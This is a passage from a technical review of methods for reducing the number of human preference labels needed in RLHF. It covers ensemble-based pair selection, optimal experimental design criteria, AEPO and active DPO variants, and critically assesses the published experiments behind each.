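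*RewardUQ* (2026), a study of uncertainty in reward models, describes a common alternative without separate random networks. This method penalises each head for moving away from its random starting weights and measures uncertainty by the standard deviation of the heads' scores. That measure can mislead because preference labels determine only the differences between scores. If one head adds 5 to every score, it predicts the same choices, but the standard deviation can rise. Asghari and colleagues avoid this problem by measuring how much the heads disagree about the probability of a choice, where any such constant cancels out.

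### Choosing the pair to label

Sixteen responses form 120 pairs. Each of the 100 ensemble members predicts, for every pair, the probability that the annotator will prefer the first response. The system sends the annotator the pair whose predictions have the highest variance.

Suppose there are only three ensemble members and four explanations of why the sky is blue. One uses bouncing balls, one uses wavelengths, one is a reworded version of the bouncing balls explanation, and one is off topic. The members give them these scores:

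| Response | Member 1 | Member 2 | Member 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bouncing balls | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Wavelengths | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Reworded bouncing balls | 2.9 | 3 | 3.1 |
| Off topic | 0 | −1 | −2 |

The Bradley–Terry formula turns the differences into probabilities that the bouncing balls response wins:

| Bouncing balls against | Member 1 | Member 2 | Member 3 | Average | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
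| Wavelengths | 88% | 50% | 12% | 50% | 0.097 |
| Reworded bouncing balls | 52% | 50% | 48% | 50% | 0.0004 |
| Off topic | 95% | 98% | 99% | 98% | 0.0003 |

For the first pair, the average is 0.5 and the members differ from it by 0.38, 0 and −0.38. The average of the squared differences is 0.097, the highest variance of the six possible pairs, so the system requests a label for bouncing balls against wavelengths.

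The average prediction is 50% for both of the first two pairs, so a rule that selects pairs with average predictions near 50% would treat them alike. On one pair, the members disagree about whether annotators prefer analogies or technical terms, and a label would help to settle that. On the other, they agree that the reworded response is about equally good, so a label would be nearly random.

Asghari and colleagues give similar examples from their system. In one, the prompt is to classify a comment about water in food as positive or negative. The lowest-variance pair is "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", while the highest-variance pair is "positive" and "Neutral.", which is clearly the more informative comparison to label.

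These examples come from the ensemble before it had seen any labels. Its disagreement came from random weights, so it reflected how differently the language model represented the two responses rather than uncertainty about the annotator's preferences. Early in training, the method therefore works largely by avoiding near-duplicates. This could save many labels on prompts with short answers, where a policy that chooses each token from only five candidates will often repeat itself. The researchers didn't compare their method with picking the two most different responses, so it is unclear how much the ensemble adds.

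### What 20,000 labels achieved

All three alternatives did much better than the offline method, and information-directed exploration did best. Asghari and colleagues contrast their more than tenfold reduction in labels with the two- to fivefold reductions in earlier work on choosing informative comparisons, which used a narrower range of prompts.

Banerjee and colleagues estimate that a human label costs $1.30, so 200,000 labels would cost $260,000 and 20,000 would cost $26,000. The smaller budget also requires about 640,000 rollouts, but these would add only about $50 at their prices for a small model. These figures exclude the cost of training.

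The label counts leave out the simulator comparisons used to select policies and tune settings. For each offline run, the researchers saved the policy every 160 updates and kept the version with the highest win rate on the 1,000 prompts reserved for choosing settings. A run on 200,000 labels has about 20 such versions, so this selection took about 20,000 comparisons, as many as all the labels the online system used. The selection helped the offline method, so counting these comparisons would increase the online system's saving in labels. All the methods also used the simulator for tuning, which a developer paying human annotators couldn't do as freely.

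The researchers also tried updating the policy online directly from the labels, without a reward model. Their best version did somewhat better than offline RLHF but much worse than online RLHF. Fresh labels therefore helped on their own, but helped much more with a reward model that could score more responses. This fits the earlier finding by Swamy and colleagues that rollouts help even when they add no new preference information.

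### How much comes from choosing pairs

The four methods differ in more than the source of their labels:

| | Offline and periodic | Online | Information-directed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pair sent to the annotator | Random | Random | Highest variance among 16 responses |
| Pairs used to train the policy | Random | Labelled pair, and best and worst of 16 | Labelled pair, and best and worst of 16 |
| Extra prompts without labels | No | Yes | Yes |
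| Affirmative nudge | No | Yes | Yes |

The online and information-directed methods train the policy in the same way and differ mainly in which pair they send to the annotator. The information-directed method also has a larger main head, but the researchers found that larger heads didn't improve the other methods. Its clear advantage over plain online training is therefore good evidence that its choice of pairs helped, at least in this system.

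That advantage may not come entirely from a better reward model, because the policy also trains on the labelled pair. The policy could learn more directly from two very different responses than from two near-duplicates.

It is harder to tell how much of the gain came from labelling fresh responses, because the online methods also train on pairs whose scores are further apart. If the scores of 16 responses are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, two picked at random differ by about 1.1 points on average, while the best and worst differ by about 3.5. The corresponding reinforcement signals are about 0.26 and 0.47. An offline developer could also sample 16 responses and train on the best and worst without buying more labels.

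The amount of policy training doesn't seem to explain the tenfold saving. Counting each pair in both orders, the offline policy had trained on up to 400,000 pairs after using 200,000 labels. The online policy had trained on about 160,000 after using 20,000.

Asghari and colleagues say they developed all four methods by trial and error, so they may have tried stronger pairs or a nudge offline and found no benefit. But they don't report such a test, and they give the tenfold reduction in labels only for the complete system. A developer who adopts online labelling without the other changes shouldn't expect the same reduction.

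### The projected thousandfold saving

The researchers also predict that their system would need only 1 million labels to match offline RLHF with 1 billion. To get this figure, they fitted a curve to the win rates of each method:

w(n) = 1 − ½ · (n / a)^(−b)

Here n is the number of labels, a is the number at which the curve reaches 50%, and b sets how quickly the win rate approaches 100%. If b is larger for the online curve than for the offline one, the saving grows with the budget. A tenfold saving at 20,000 labels and a thousandfold saving at 1 million imply that the online b is about 2.2 times the offline one. Doubling the budget then multiplies the saving by about 2.3.

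The projection is very sensitive to this ratio. If the saving at 20,000 labels is tenfold, the saving at 1 million is about 230-fold with a ratio of 1.8 and about 3,500-fold with a ratio of 2.5.

With 200,000 training prompts, the online curve also has to be extended at least fivefold beyond the data to reach 1 million labels, and the offline curve 5,000-fold to reach 1 billion. Both curves are assumed to approach a win rate of 100%, but a model with 9 billion parameters may level off well below that. If the online policy levels off first, the saving at 1 million labels will be smaller than predicted, but if the offline policy does, it may never catch up.

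A large saving in labels can also correspond to a moderate difference in quality. In an invented example, the offline win rate is 60% at 20,000 labels and 68% at 200,000, while the online system reaches 68% at 20,000, a tenfold saving. If the curves continue as projected, the win rates at 1 million labels are 86% online and 73% offline. The offline method needs a billion labels to close this 13-point gap because its curve is so flat.

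A developer with a small budget will learn more by extending the curves to fewer labels. The same two headline figures imply that the saving is only about two- or threefold at 5,000 labels and disappears at a few thousand or fewer. This estimate is rough because the formula fits the start of training poorly. It gives a win rate below 50% when n is less than a, although an untrained policy should score exactly 50% against itself. But if the saving grows with the budget, a developer with 5,000 labels can't count on the tenfold figure.

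### Evidence from outside the experiment

The experiment used the same simulator to supply the labels, choose the settings and judge the final policies, with no human annotators. A method that learned the simulator's quirks more efficiently would therefore look better even if people didn't prefer its responses.

Nobody appears to have replicated the full system. Asghari and colleagues say they don't intend to give enough detail to reproduce their results. They don't report values for ε, β or η, and their prompts come from an internal collection.

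*Efficient Exploration, Reasoning, and Training-Free MTP*, a review in the AI paper newsletter The Weekly Salt, treats the tenfold saving as solid within the simulator but notes that the thousandfold figure is an extrapolation. It also cautions that the scaling may not hold with real annotators, different prompts or stronger starting models. The review seems fair, although it adds no new data.

Earlier work by members of the same team also supports using uncertainty to guide labelling. In *Efficient Exploration for LLMs*, Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues (2024) found that doing so with a method called double Thompson sampling improved reward models when the policy stayed fixed.

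An independent test of a similar rule was less encouraging. In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) had 30 open models respond to each prompt and used an ensemble to choose one pair of responses for an LLM judge to label. One of their rules, InfoMax, picks the pair with the widest range of plausible preference probabilities, which is close to picking the pair with the highest variance. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on the labelled pairs with DPO, and separately trained a reward model on the same pairs.

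With DPO, InfoMax improved the policy's average score on four benchmarks by 0.016, compared with 0.046 for random pairs. The reward model improved by 0.297 with InfoMax and 0.278 with random pairs, which is no clear benefit because Melikidze and colleagues treat differences below 0.02 as too small to be significant.

The two experiments differ in ways that could explain this. DPO trains directly on the labelled pair, so it benefits from a clear difference in quality, which the most uncertain pairs may lack. Asghari and colleagues' system can use a label on an uncertain pair to improve its reward model, then use that model to find clearer pairs for training the policy. The responses in Melikidze and colleagues' experiment also came from 30 different models, so random pairs were already varied. If much of the benefit of high-variance pairs comes from avoiding near-duplicates, that benefit should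 be smaller in their experiment. The results suggest that a developer who trains with DPO on a fixed batch shouldn't simply label the most uncertain pairs.

Singhal and colleagues provide the closest independent support for the full loop. They combine online training with an ensemble in a way similar to the Google DeepMind system, though they don't replicate it. Their method collects labels for prompts on which the ensemble disagrees and uses synthetic labels for the rest. They tested it on open models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, measured length-corrected win rates with a judge that wasn't used in training, and published their code.

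On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the method reached 40.6% with 6,600 labels, while online DPO reached 40.5% with 38,400. On Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, it reached 13.6% with 6,800 labels, while online DPO reached 12.9% with 64,000. The method therefore used about one-sixth as many labels on Llama and less than one-ninth as many on Qwen as the online DPO baseline, which already labels fresh responses at every step.

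The exact ratios are uncertain because each of these figures comes from a single run, and small changes in win rate affect the ratios a lot when the baseline is improving slowly. The Qwen policy's win rate, for example, rose to 16.2% at 19,400 labels and then fell to 15.3%, averaged over three runs, at 31,500. The labels also came from a reward model that always chose the higher-scoring response, so they had none of the noise in human judgements. But an outside judge also found the improvement, so it can't be only the result of learning that reward model's quirks.

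## Choosing comparisons in one batch before labelling begins

Asghari and colleagues' system uses each set of 64 labels to choose the next 64 pairs. A developer who sends every pair to the annotators at once has to choose them all before seeing any labels.

The developer can still choose good comparisons, because responses cost little to generate. In the earlier example, where 1% of the reference policy's responses use an everyday analogy, only about 20 of 1,000 random pairs show whether annotators like analogies. If the policy instead writes 20 responses to each of 5,500 prompts, about 1,000 prompts will have at least one response with an analogy. The developer can then use all 1,000 labels on pairs where only one response has an analogy. The 110,000 responses would cost about $9 at Banerjee and colleagues' prices.

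Annotators also care about accuracy, tone and length, and a batch picked only to learn about analogies may contain little information about those. The developer therefore needs a rule for dividing the labels among all these qualities. This is a problem in optimal experimental design, the branch of statistics that studies which measurements to take when their number is limited.

### The trace criterion

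Han and colleagues derive such a rule from the policy's shortfall in J. In the simplest version of their model, the policy is a set of weights θ on the responses' features φ(x, y), as in the coverage argument. Only differences in features are informative, so each pair gets a vector

g = β · (φ(x, y₁) − φ(x, y₂))

The information matrix of a design D, written Σ_D, is the average of g gᵀ over the pairs that D selects. It is large in directions of feature space where the selected responses differ a lot.

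The policy's Fisher matrix, I, is the covariance of the features across the optimal policy's responses, averaged over prompts. It is large in directions where a small error in the weights would change the policy's behaviour a lot. Kim and colleagues call the same matrix V(π⋆) and use it to define coverage.

The criterion is to choose D so as to minimise

tr(I · Σ_D⁻¹)

where tr, the trace, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. (The inverse leaves out directions that no comparison can reveal, such as adding the same amount to every score.) With a single feature, the trace is just I divided by Σ_D. In the analogy example, Σ_D is proportional to the share of pairs in which exactly one response has an analogy. Raising that share from 2% to 100% therefore divides the trace by 50.

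The trace appears because J is flat at its maximum, so small errors in the weights cost little. If Δ is the error in θ, the shortfall is about (β/2) · Δᵀ I Δ. When the two responses in each pair have similar scores, the covariance of Δ after n labels is about 4 Σ_D⁻¹ / n. Combining the two gives

shortfall ≈ (2β / n) · tr(I · Σ_D⁻¹)

Han and colleagues prove upper and lower bounds of this form. Once n is large enough, the shortfall of a DPO policy is, with high probability, at most a constant times the trace divided by n. For any way of training on the labels, the shortfall averaged over a range of plausible values of θ is at least (β / 2n) times the trace. Halving the trace therefore helps about as much as doubling the number of labels.

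The proof assumes that labels follow the Bradley–Terry model and that the policy class contains the optimal policy. The pool must also be varied, because if all the responses to a prompt are near-duplicates, the policy will improve little whichever pairs are chosen.

### A worked example with three responses

Suppose a prompt has three possible responses. A and B each use a different analogy, and C is about wavelengths. The reference policy generates A, B and C with probabilities 0.05, 0.15 and 0.80, and the optimal policy generates them with probabilities 0.45, 0.45 and 0.10.

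Let p be the optimal probabilities and w the share of labels that goes to each pair. If each response has its own weight, the trace is 1/β² times

T = [p_A p_B (w_AC + w_BC) + p_A p_C (w_AB + w_BC) + p_B p_C (w_AB + w_AC)] / (w_AB w_AC + w_AB w_BC + w_AC w_BC)

The products of the optimal probabilities are 0.2025 for A and B and 0.045 for each of the other pairs. Collecting terms gives

T = [0.09 w_AB + 0.2475 (w_AC + w_BC)] / (w_AB w_AC + w_AB w_BC + w_AC w_BC)

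With uniform shares of one third, the numerator is 0.195 and the denominator 0.333, so T is 0.585.

If both responses are drawn independently from the reference policy, the chance of each pair is proportional to the product of the two responses' reference probabilities, which is 0.0075 for A and B, 0.04 for A and C, and 0.12 for B and C. After discarding draws where both responses are the same, the shares are 4.5%, 23.9% and 71.6%. The numerator is then 0.240 and the denominator 0.214, so T is 1.12.

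By symmetry, the best design gives A–C and B–C equal shares, which leaves only w_AB to vary. T is lowest when w_AB is about 0.528.

| Design | A–B | A–C | B–C | T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 52.8% | 23.6% | 23.6% | 0.539 |
| Uniform | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 0.585 |
| Pairs from the reference policy | 4.5% | 23.9% | 71.6% | 1.12 |

Pairs from the reference policy therefore need about 2.1 times as many labels as the best design, while uniform pairs need 8.5% more than the best design. By the approximation above, reaching a shortfall of 0.01 at β = 0.1 takes about 1,080 labels with the best design, 1,170 with uniform pairs and 2,250 with reference pairs. The optimal policy gives A or B 90% of the time, so the comparison between those two matters most, but fewer than one in twenty reference pairs compares them.

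"Uniform" here means uniform over distinct responses. A pool of 20 responses sampled from the reference policy for this prompt would contain about 16 copies of C, and picking two entries at random from it is the same as drawing pairs from the reference policy. Real responses are rarely identical, but many differ only in wording, so a developer should group near-duplicates before choosing pairs. The pool also has to be large enough to contain the good responses, since 20 draws from this reference policy include A only 64% of the time.

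The penalty for uniform choice is small here because there are only three responses. Suppose instead that there are 20, and the optimal policy gives two of them 45% of the time each and divides the remaining 10% equally among the other 18. T is then 5.65 for uniform pairs and 2.34 for the best design, so uniform choice needs 2.4 times as many labels.

### Computing the design from the reference policy

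The best design depends on the optimal policy, which nobody knows before labelling. Han and colleagues propose using the reference policy instead. They prove that if the two policies are close enough, the resulting design is nearly as good as the best one, and that the difference vanishes as the policies converge. But how close they must be depends on constants that a developer can't easily work out for a language model.

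In the three-response example, the reference policy is too far from the optimal one to produce a good design. A design computed from the reference probabilities gives 17.3% of the labels to A–B, 28.1% to A–C and 54.6% to B–C. Its true trace is 0.743, which is 27% worse than uniform choice. The reference policy almost always gives C, so the calculation assigns most of the labels to comparisons with C.

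The scores don't have to differ much for this to happen. At β = 0.1, the optimal policy in the example arises when A scores only 0.11 points above B and 0.43 above C. A developer who expects training to change the policy substantially may do better by spreading labels evenly over distinct responses. The design based on the reference policy is better suited to a final round of training, when the policy is already close to its target.

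The criterion also leaves out how predictable each label is. Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, show that the information in a comparison is g gᵀ multiplied by p(1 − p), where p is the chance that the first response wins. This factor is at most 0.25 and is close to zero when the outcome is almost certain. They compare such a label to a chess match between a world champion and a beginner, from which we learn little about either player.

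At β = 0.1, the factor is between 0.239 and 0.249 for all three pairs in the example, so leaving it out barely matters. At β = 1, the same two policies imply a score gap of 4.3 points between A and C, and the factor for that pair falls to 0.014. With the factor included, the design that looked best without it needs about a third more labels than the true best design and 11% more than uniform choice. This is consistent with the bounds, which hold only up to constants that depend on how large the scores can be.

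### Experiments with the trace criterion

In simulations that match their theory, Han and colleagues found that the design computed from the reference policy did almost as well as the one computed from the optimal policy. Pairs sampled uniformly did worse, and pairs sampled from the reference policy did poorly. In the simplest of these simulations, they made the true scores nearly equal, which helps keep the reference and optimal policies close.

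They also tested their design on 200 simulated prompts with 16 responses each and 12 features. Depending on the budget, its shortfall was 4% to 44% smaller than that of Dope, an earlier method based on experimental design. If the shortfall is inversely proportional to the number of labels, Dope would need 4% to 80% more labels to match it. The design's shortfall was also 58% to 61% smaller than that of a one-batch version of ActiveDPO, which normally chooses comparisons during training.

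To apply the criterion to a language model, the developer uses the network's hidden representation at the last token of each response as that response's features. The developer then fits a linear approximation to the reference policy's log-probabilities and uses it to estimate the Fisher matrix. An optimisation algorithm assigns a weight to every candidate pair, and the developer samples pairs according to these weights. None of these steps requires a preference label.

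The first language model experiment trained GPT-2-large, a small model from 2019, to continue film reviews from the IMDb website in a positive tone. A sentiment classifier supplied the reward. The budget was 175 labels, which the researchers spent in two ways:

- To test the choice of prompts, they generated two responses to each of 1,000 prompts and selected 175 of the resulting pairs. The benchmark was the first 175 pairs.
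- To test the choice of responses, they generated eight responses to each of 175 prompts and selected one of the 28 possible pairs for each. The benchmark was the first two responses.

In both tests, the trace design gave policies with a better trade-off between reward and divergence from the reference policy. Results were averaged over 30 runs for the choice of prompts and 80 for the choice of responses, so the improvement is unlikely to be due to chance. But the response test compared the design with using the first two responses, which are a random pair from the reference policy. It shows that the design beats ordinary practice, but not that it beats a simpler rule such as choosing two very different responses.

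The other experiment used Anthropic-HH, a public dataset of comparisons about helpfulness and harmlessness, and a policy with 2.8 billion parameters. The researchers selected 80,400 or 96,480 pairs from a pool of 160,800. GPT-4.1 compared the trained policy's responses with the preferred responses in the dataset. The trace design had the higher win rate at both budgets and all three sampling temperatures, which control how random the policy's responses are.

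This is weak evidence about a small label budget. Every pair in the pool already had a label, and each prompt had only one pair, so the experiment didn't test generating many responses and labelling a few. The researchers had also trained the starting policy to imitate the preferred response in all 160,800 pairs, so both methods had benefited from every label before selection began.

The benchmark was the first 80,400 or 96,480 pairs in the dataset. If the dataset isn't in random order, these pairs may cover a different mix of topics from the test prompts, which would put the benchmark at a disadvantage. At the larger budget, the two training sets must share at least a third of their pairs. Each win rate comes from 500 prompts and has a standard error of about 2 points, so small differences between the methods may be due to chance.

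### Older criteria and the problem of near-ties

Earlier work on choosing comparisons mostly used two general-purpose criteria. A D-optimal design maximises the determinant of the information matrix, which minimises the volume of the region where the true weights are likely to lie. A G-optimal design, as in Kim and colleagues' two-round plan, minimises the largest prediction variance. As *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains, Kiefer and Wolfowitz proved in 1960 that a D-optimal design for a linear model is also G-optimal, and that its largest prediction variance equals the number of dimensions, d.

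In the three-response example, both criteria choose the uniform design. The determinant is proportional to the denominator of T, which is largest when the shares are equal. Neither criterion accounts for how rarely the optimal policy gives C, so they require 8.5% more labels here and 2.4 times as many in the 20-response version. But they also don't require a guess about the optimal policy, so a poor reference policy can't distort the design.

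Shen and colleagues recommend D-optimality for reward models because it is simple to compute. It doesn't require inverting the information matrix or deciding in advance which predictions matter. They compared eight selection rules on two datasets with three language models of 2 to 8 billion parameters. Two versions of D-optimality, applied to the features in the reward model's last layer, gave the best and most stable results. Allowing comparisons between responses to different prompts made labelling considerably more efficient. DPO can't use such labels directly, because Z(x) cancels only when both responses answer the same prompt.

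Both versions include the factor p(1 − p), which the researchers estimate from the current reward model. Before labelling begins, a developer has no such model and has to treat p as one half for every pair. *Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024), which uses D-optimality to choose annotators as well as comparisons, points out that designs without this factor aren't guaranteed to be optimal.

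Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, argue that D- and G-optimality are the wrong criteria for learning preferences. Both depend only on the width of the confidence interval for each score difference, not on where the interval lies. If one pair has a wide interval from 1 to 5, we already know which response is better. A label is more useful for getting the ranking right on another pair whose interval runs from −0.5 to 0.7, because that interval includes zero and we don't yet know which response is better.

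They propose labelling the pair with the greatest remaining uncertainty, defined as half the interval's width minus the distance from its centre to zero. This is 2 − 3 = −1 for the first pair above and 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 for the second.

Zhao and Jun's rule can need far fewer labels than a method based on G-optimality when a few comparisons are close. They analyse a case with d independent comparisons, one with a score gap of ε and the rest with a gap of 1. The G-optimality method divides its labels almost evenly and needs on the order of d/ε² to rank every pair correctly, while their rule needs on the order of d + 1/ε². With d = 100 and ε = 0.1, that is 10,000 labels compared with 200, ignoring constants and logarithms.

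On Anthropic-HH, they trained a linear reward model on features from a fixed 2-billion-parameter language model, collecting labels in batches of 50. Their rule gave the most accurate reward models over 50 runs. D-optimality did well at first but then improved little. They also used the trained reward models to pick the best of eight responses to each of 1,000 prompts. Two larger reward models rated the picks from their rule above those from all five alternatives. However, the advantage over D-optimality was small, and some of the confidence intervals included zero.

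The critique matters little for a single batch. Before any labels arrive, every estimated score difference is zero, so every interval is centred on zero and the remaining uncertainty is half the interval's width. Zhao and Jun's rule therefore starts by choosing the same kind of pair as G-optimality.

Ranking every pair correctly is also a different goal from improving the policy. When two responses' scores differ by 0.01, finding out which is better takes on the order of 10,000 labels. But at β = 0.1, a policy that treats the two responses as equal gets the ratio of their probabilities wrong by only about 10%, which has almost no effect on J. Zhao and Jun acknowledge that the link between a reward model's performance and the final policy is still an open question.

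### Choosing diverse and representative responses

A simpler approach uses only the text of the responses. Jinnai and Honda (2025), in *Annotation-Efficient Language Model Alignment via Diverse and Representative Response Texts*, present a method called AEPO, which generates up to 128 responses to each prompt and selects two for labelling. It measures the distance d between two responses with a sentence embedding model, which turns each text into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning. For each pair, it calculates

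score(y₁, y₂) = λ · d(y₁, y₂) − m(y₁) − m(y₂)

where m(y) is the average distance from y to the responses in the pool. The first term favours pairs that differ from each other. The other two favour responses that resemble many others in the pool, because a label on a typical response should be informative about more of them. The setting λ balances the two aims.

Suppose a pool of ten responses contains five wavelength explanations, four bouncing balls explanations and one off-topic response. Two explanations of the same kind are 0.1 apart, two of different kinds are 0.5 apart, and the off-topic response is 0.9 from everything else. The average distance m is 0.33 for a wavelength explanation, 0.37 for a bouncing balls explanation and 0.81 for the off-topic response.

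| Pair | λ = 0 | λ = 1 | λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two wavelength explanations | −0.66 | −0.56 | −0.46 |
| Wavelengths and bouncing balls | −0.70 | −0.20 | 0.30 |
| Wavelengths and off topic | −1.14 | −0.24 | 0.66 |

AEPO picks two near-duplicates at λ = 0, picks the useful comparison at λ = 1, and wastes the label on the off-topic response at λ = 2.

Jinnai and Honda tested AEPO with DPO on a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. One reward model supplied the labels, and a different one compared the trained policies with the starting policy. The win rates below are averages over three runs, taken from an earlier version of the paper, *Annotation-Efficient Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment* (2024). All three rows use the same number of annotations, where each response the annotator scores counts as one annotation.

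| Responses to label | General instructions | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random pair | 57.1% | 61.5% | 68.3% |
| All of 4, on half the prompts | 58.2% | 62.1% | 69.4% |
| AEPO pair from 128, λ = 1 | 60.3% | 62.1% | 71.6% |

AEPO improved on random pairs by about 3 points on general instructions and harmlessness, but by less than 1 point on helpfulness. On helpfulness, scoring eight responses on a quarter of the prompts did slightly better than AEPO, at 63.0%, and a second judge preferred the policy trained on random pairs to the one trained with AEPO. With λ = 0, the win rate on general instructions was 55.3%, lower than with random pairs, so most of the benefit seems to come from avoiding near-duplicates.

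Scoring all 128 responses to every prompt gave 67.3% on general instructions. AEPO achieved about 30% of full scoring's improvement over random pairs, with one sixty-fourth of the annotations.

Jinnai and Honda also tried AEPO on a task where labels are hard to obtain, teaching a Japanese language model the moral judgements common in Japan. With 800 prompts, AEPO did better than choosing pairs at random. An LLM rated how well each response agreed with existing human judgements, so no experiment had people label the selected pairs directly.

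AEPO doesn't use the policy's probabilities or any estimate of the scores, so one labelled dataset can serve several models. The disadvantage is that annotators may not care about a difference in meaning. For example, two explanations of the sky may be far apart in meaning because one mentions sunsets, but labelling which is better might do little to improve the policy.

### Using earlier labels and cheap scores

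A developer who has trained on a public preference dataset can roughly estimate response scores before buying any gold labels. In *Not All Preference Pairs Are Created Equal*, Yang, Cui and colleagues (2024) tested one way to use these estimates. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama-3 model with DPO on about 10,000 existing comparisons, then used it to generate eight responses to each new prompt. For each prompt, they labelled only the pair with the smallest difference in implicit reward.

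Choosing the pair of responses with the smallest difference in implicit reward worked better than labelling the first two responses, while choosing the largest difference worked worse. The existing policy ranked about 55% of the smallest-difference pairs correctly, compared with 63% of the largest-difference pairs, so labels on the close pairs corrected more mistakes. The rule depends on the earlier training, because without it every response has an implicit reward of zero.

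It may also work less well with human annotators. A reward model supplied the labels in this experiment, whereas people choose almost at random between two nearly equal responses. Melikidze and colleagues found that DPO did worse with the most uncertain pairs than with random ones, which is another reason for caution.

Scores from a public reward model or an LLM judge could fill the same role. In *Alignment Data Map for Efficient Preference Data Selection and Diagnosis*, Lee, Kim and colleagues use such scores to select preference data by the quality of the responses and how much it varies between them. A developer could also use the scores to improve the trace design, by multiplying each response's reference probability by exp(score/β) and computing the design from the result. If the scores are roughly right, the reweighted probabilities are a better guess at the optimal policy than the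 reference policy is. In the three-response example, using them would move labels from B–C to A–B.

The developer also has to decide how many prompts to cover. Song, Yu and colleagues found in *Scaling Data Diversity for Fine-Tuning Language Models in Human Alignment* that labelling more responses to fewer prompts worked better than covering many prompts. Jinnai and Honda's results suggest that this advantage reverses when too few prompts are covered. On general instructions, scoring four responses on half the prompts did about 1 point better than labelling a random pair on every prompt, but scoring 128 responses on one sixty-fourth of the prompts did 4 points worse.

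## Choosing comparisons while training runs

A developer who buys labels in rounds can use the early ones to decide what to ask next. Once a few hundred labels have shown that annotators like everyday analogies, another comparison on that point adds almost no information, and the next labels can go to an open question, such as how long an answer should be. Selection methods score a pool of candidate prompts or pairs and send the top ones to the annotators. They differ in how they predict which labels will be useful.

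### Entropy and reward margin

Muldrew, Hayes and colleagues (2024), in *Active Preference Learning for Large Language Models*, tested two ways to score response pairs using only the policy itself. In each round, they drew a few thousand prompts, had the current policy write two responses to each, and sent the 128 highest-scoring pairs to GPT-4 for labelling. They then used DPO to retrain the policy from its starting weights on all the labels collected so far.

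The first sign is entropy, which they estimated from eight sampled responses to a prompt:

H(x) ≈ −(1/8) · Σ log π(yₙ | x)

A prompt has high entropy when the policy spreads its probability over many different answers. This can mean the policy is uncertain, but a request for a poem also has high entropy, as does any prompt that needs a long answer, because each extra token adds to the sum.

The second sign is the reward margin, |β · h(y₁) − β · h(y₂)|, where h is the change in a response's log-probability that appears in the DPO loss. Muldrew and colleagues chose the pairs with the largest margins, hoping to find cases where the policy was confidently wrong. At a margin of 2, DPO gives a label a weight of 0.88 if it contradicts the policy and 0.12 if it agrees.

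GPT-4 also judged the results, comparing the trained model's outputs with the starting model's on film reviews and with human-written summaries on Reddit posts. The win rates are averages over nine runs, with standard errors of up to 1.3 points.

| Task | Labels | Random | Entropy | Margin | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 128 | 67% | 68% | 68% | 68% |
| Film reviews | 256 | 76% | 74% | 82% | 81% |
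| Film reviews | 512 | 84% | 84% | 87% | 89% |
| Film reviews | 768 | 88% | 89% | 90% | 92% |
| Reddit summaries | 128 | 51% | 51% | 52% | 53% |
| Reddit summaries | 256 | 55% | 57% | 56% | 55% |
| Reddit summaries | 512 | 56% | 58% | 60% | 59% |

Selecting by entropy alone helped little. The margin rule made no difference in the first round, when the policy is still identical to the reference policy and every margin is zero. It did best in the second round on film reviews, where random selection would have needed about 450 labels to match its result with 256. By 768 labels, its lead over random selection had fallen to 2 points.

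Yang and colleagues found that small margins worked better, but their policy had already trained on existing comparisons, which may explain the difference. A large margin suggests a mistake only while the policy still misranks many large-margin pairs. If it ranks 80% of them correctly, the average DPO weight at a margin of 2 is 0.27, compared with 0.5 for a pair with no margin. Early in training, choosing large margins may also help by excluding near-duplicates, whose margins are close to zero.

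### Rules that remember earlier labels

A margin doesn't reflect whether the developer has already paid for a similar comparison. Kveton, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Active Learning for Direct Preference Optimization*, adapted D-optimal design to take this into account. Each candidate pair gets the score

β² · p(1 − p) · φᵀ H⁻¹ φ

where φ is the difference between the two responses' features in the policy's last layer, and p is the current policy's estimate of the chance that the first response wins. H adds up the terms β² · p(1 − p) · φφᵀ for all the pairs chosen so far, plus a small constant that makes it invertible.

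Suppose there are two features, analogies and length, with β = 1, p = ½ and H starting as the identity matrix. A pair that differs by one unit in either feature scores 0.25. Each label on analogies adds 0.25 to the first diagonal entry of H, so after 12 of them that entry is 4. The next comparison about analogies then scores 0.06, while one about length still scores 0.25.

Kveton and colleagues proved that the largest error in the policy's log-odds over the pairs in the pool shrinks in proportion to d/√n for d features and n labels. Zhao and Jun's objection about pairs whose order is already clear applies to this rule, as it does to D-optimal designs in general. It is stronger here than in a single batch because the estimates move away from zero as labels arrive. The factor p(1 − p) only partly addresses this objection.

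The evidence for the rule is thin. In a simulation built from image features, one version matched random selection's best result with a quarter of the labels, but that version had used all 65,536 labels to decide which ones to keep. Kveton and colleagues tested language models with 5,000 prompts from a public dataset and measured how well the policy ranked stored responses. Ranking accuracy showed no clear trend. They didn't measure win rates, and Tang and colleagues found that ranking accuracy hardly predicts them.

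Lin, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *ActiveDPO*, replaced the last-layer features with gradients. The gradient of a response's implicit reward lists how much each of the policy's parameters affects that reward, so the difference between two gradients describes what training on the pair would change. Each pair gets the score

√(gᵀ V⁻¹ g), where g = ∇r(x, y₁) − ∇r(x, y₂)

and V accumulates g gᵀ over the pairs chosen so far. A full gradient has billions of entries, so they computed it only for a small set of added weights and compressed the result to 8,192 numbers by random projection. They also scaled every gradient to the same length, because its size otherwise depends on how long the response is. V changes after each choice, which keeps one batch from filling up with similar pairs.

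In every round, Lin and colleagues generated 3,000 candidate pairs and labelled 50 of them. Across two tasks and three models of 2 to 7 billion parameters, the policies trained this way generally earned higher rewards than policies trained on random pairs. The margin rule worked well on Gemma-2B, but on Llama-2-7B it helped in the first round and then did worse than random selection. Their explanation, also suggested above, is that later in training the pairs with large margins are mostly ones the policy already ranks correctly.

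For each task, a single public reward model both supplied the labels and scored the results, on only 100 prompts. Lin and colleagues also acknowledge that the differences between selection methods tend to shrink with larger models and noisy datasets.

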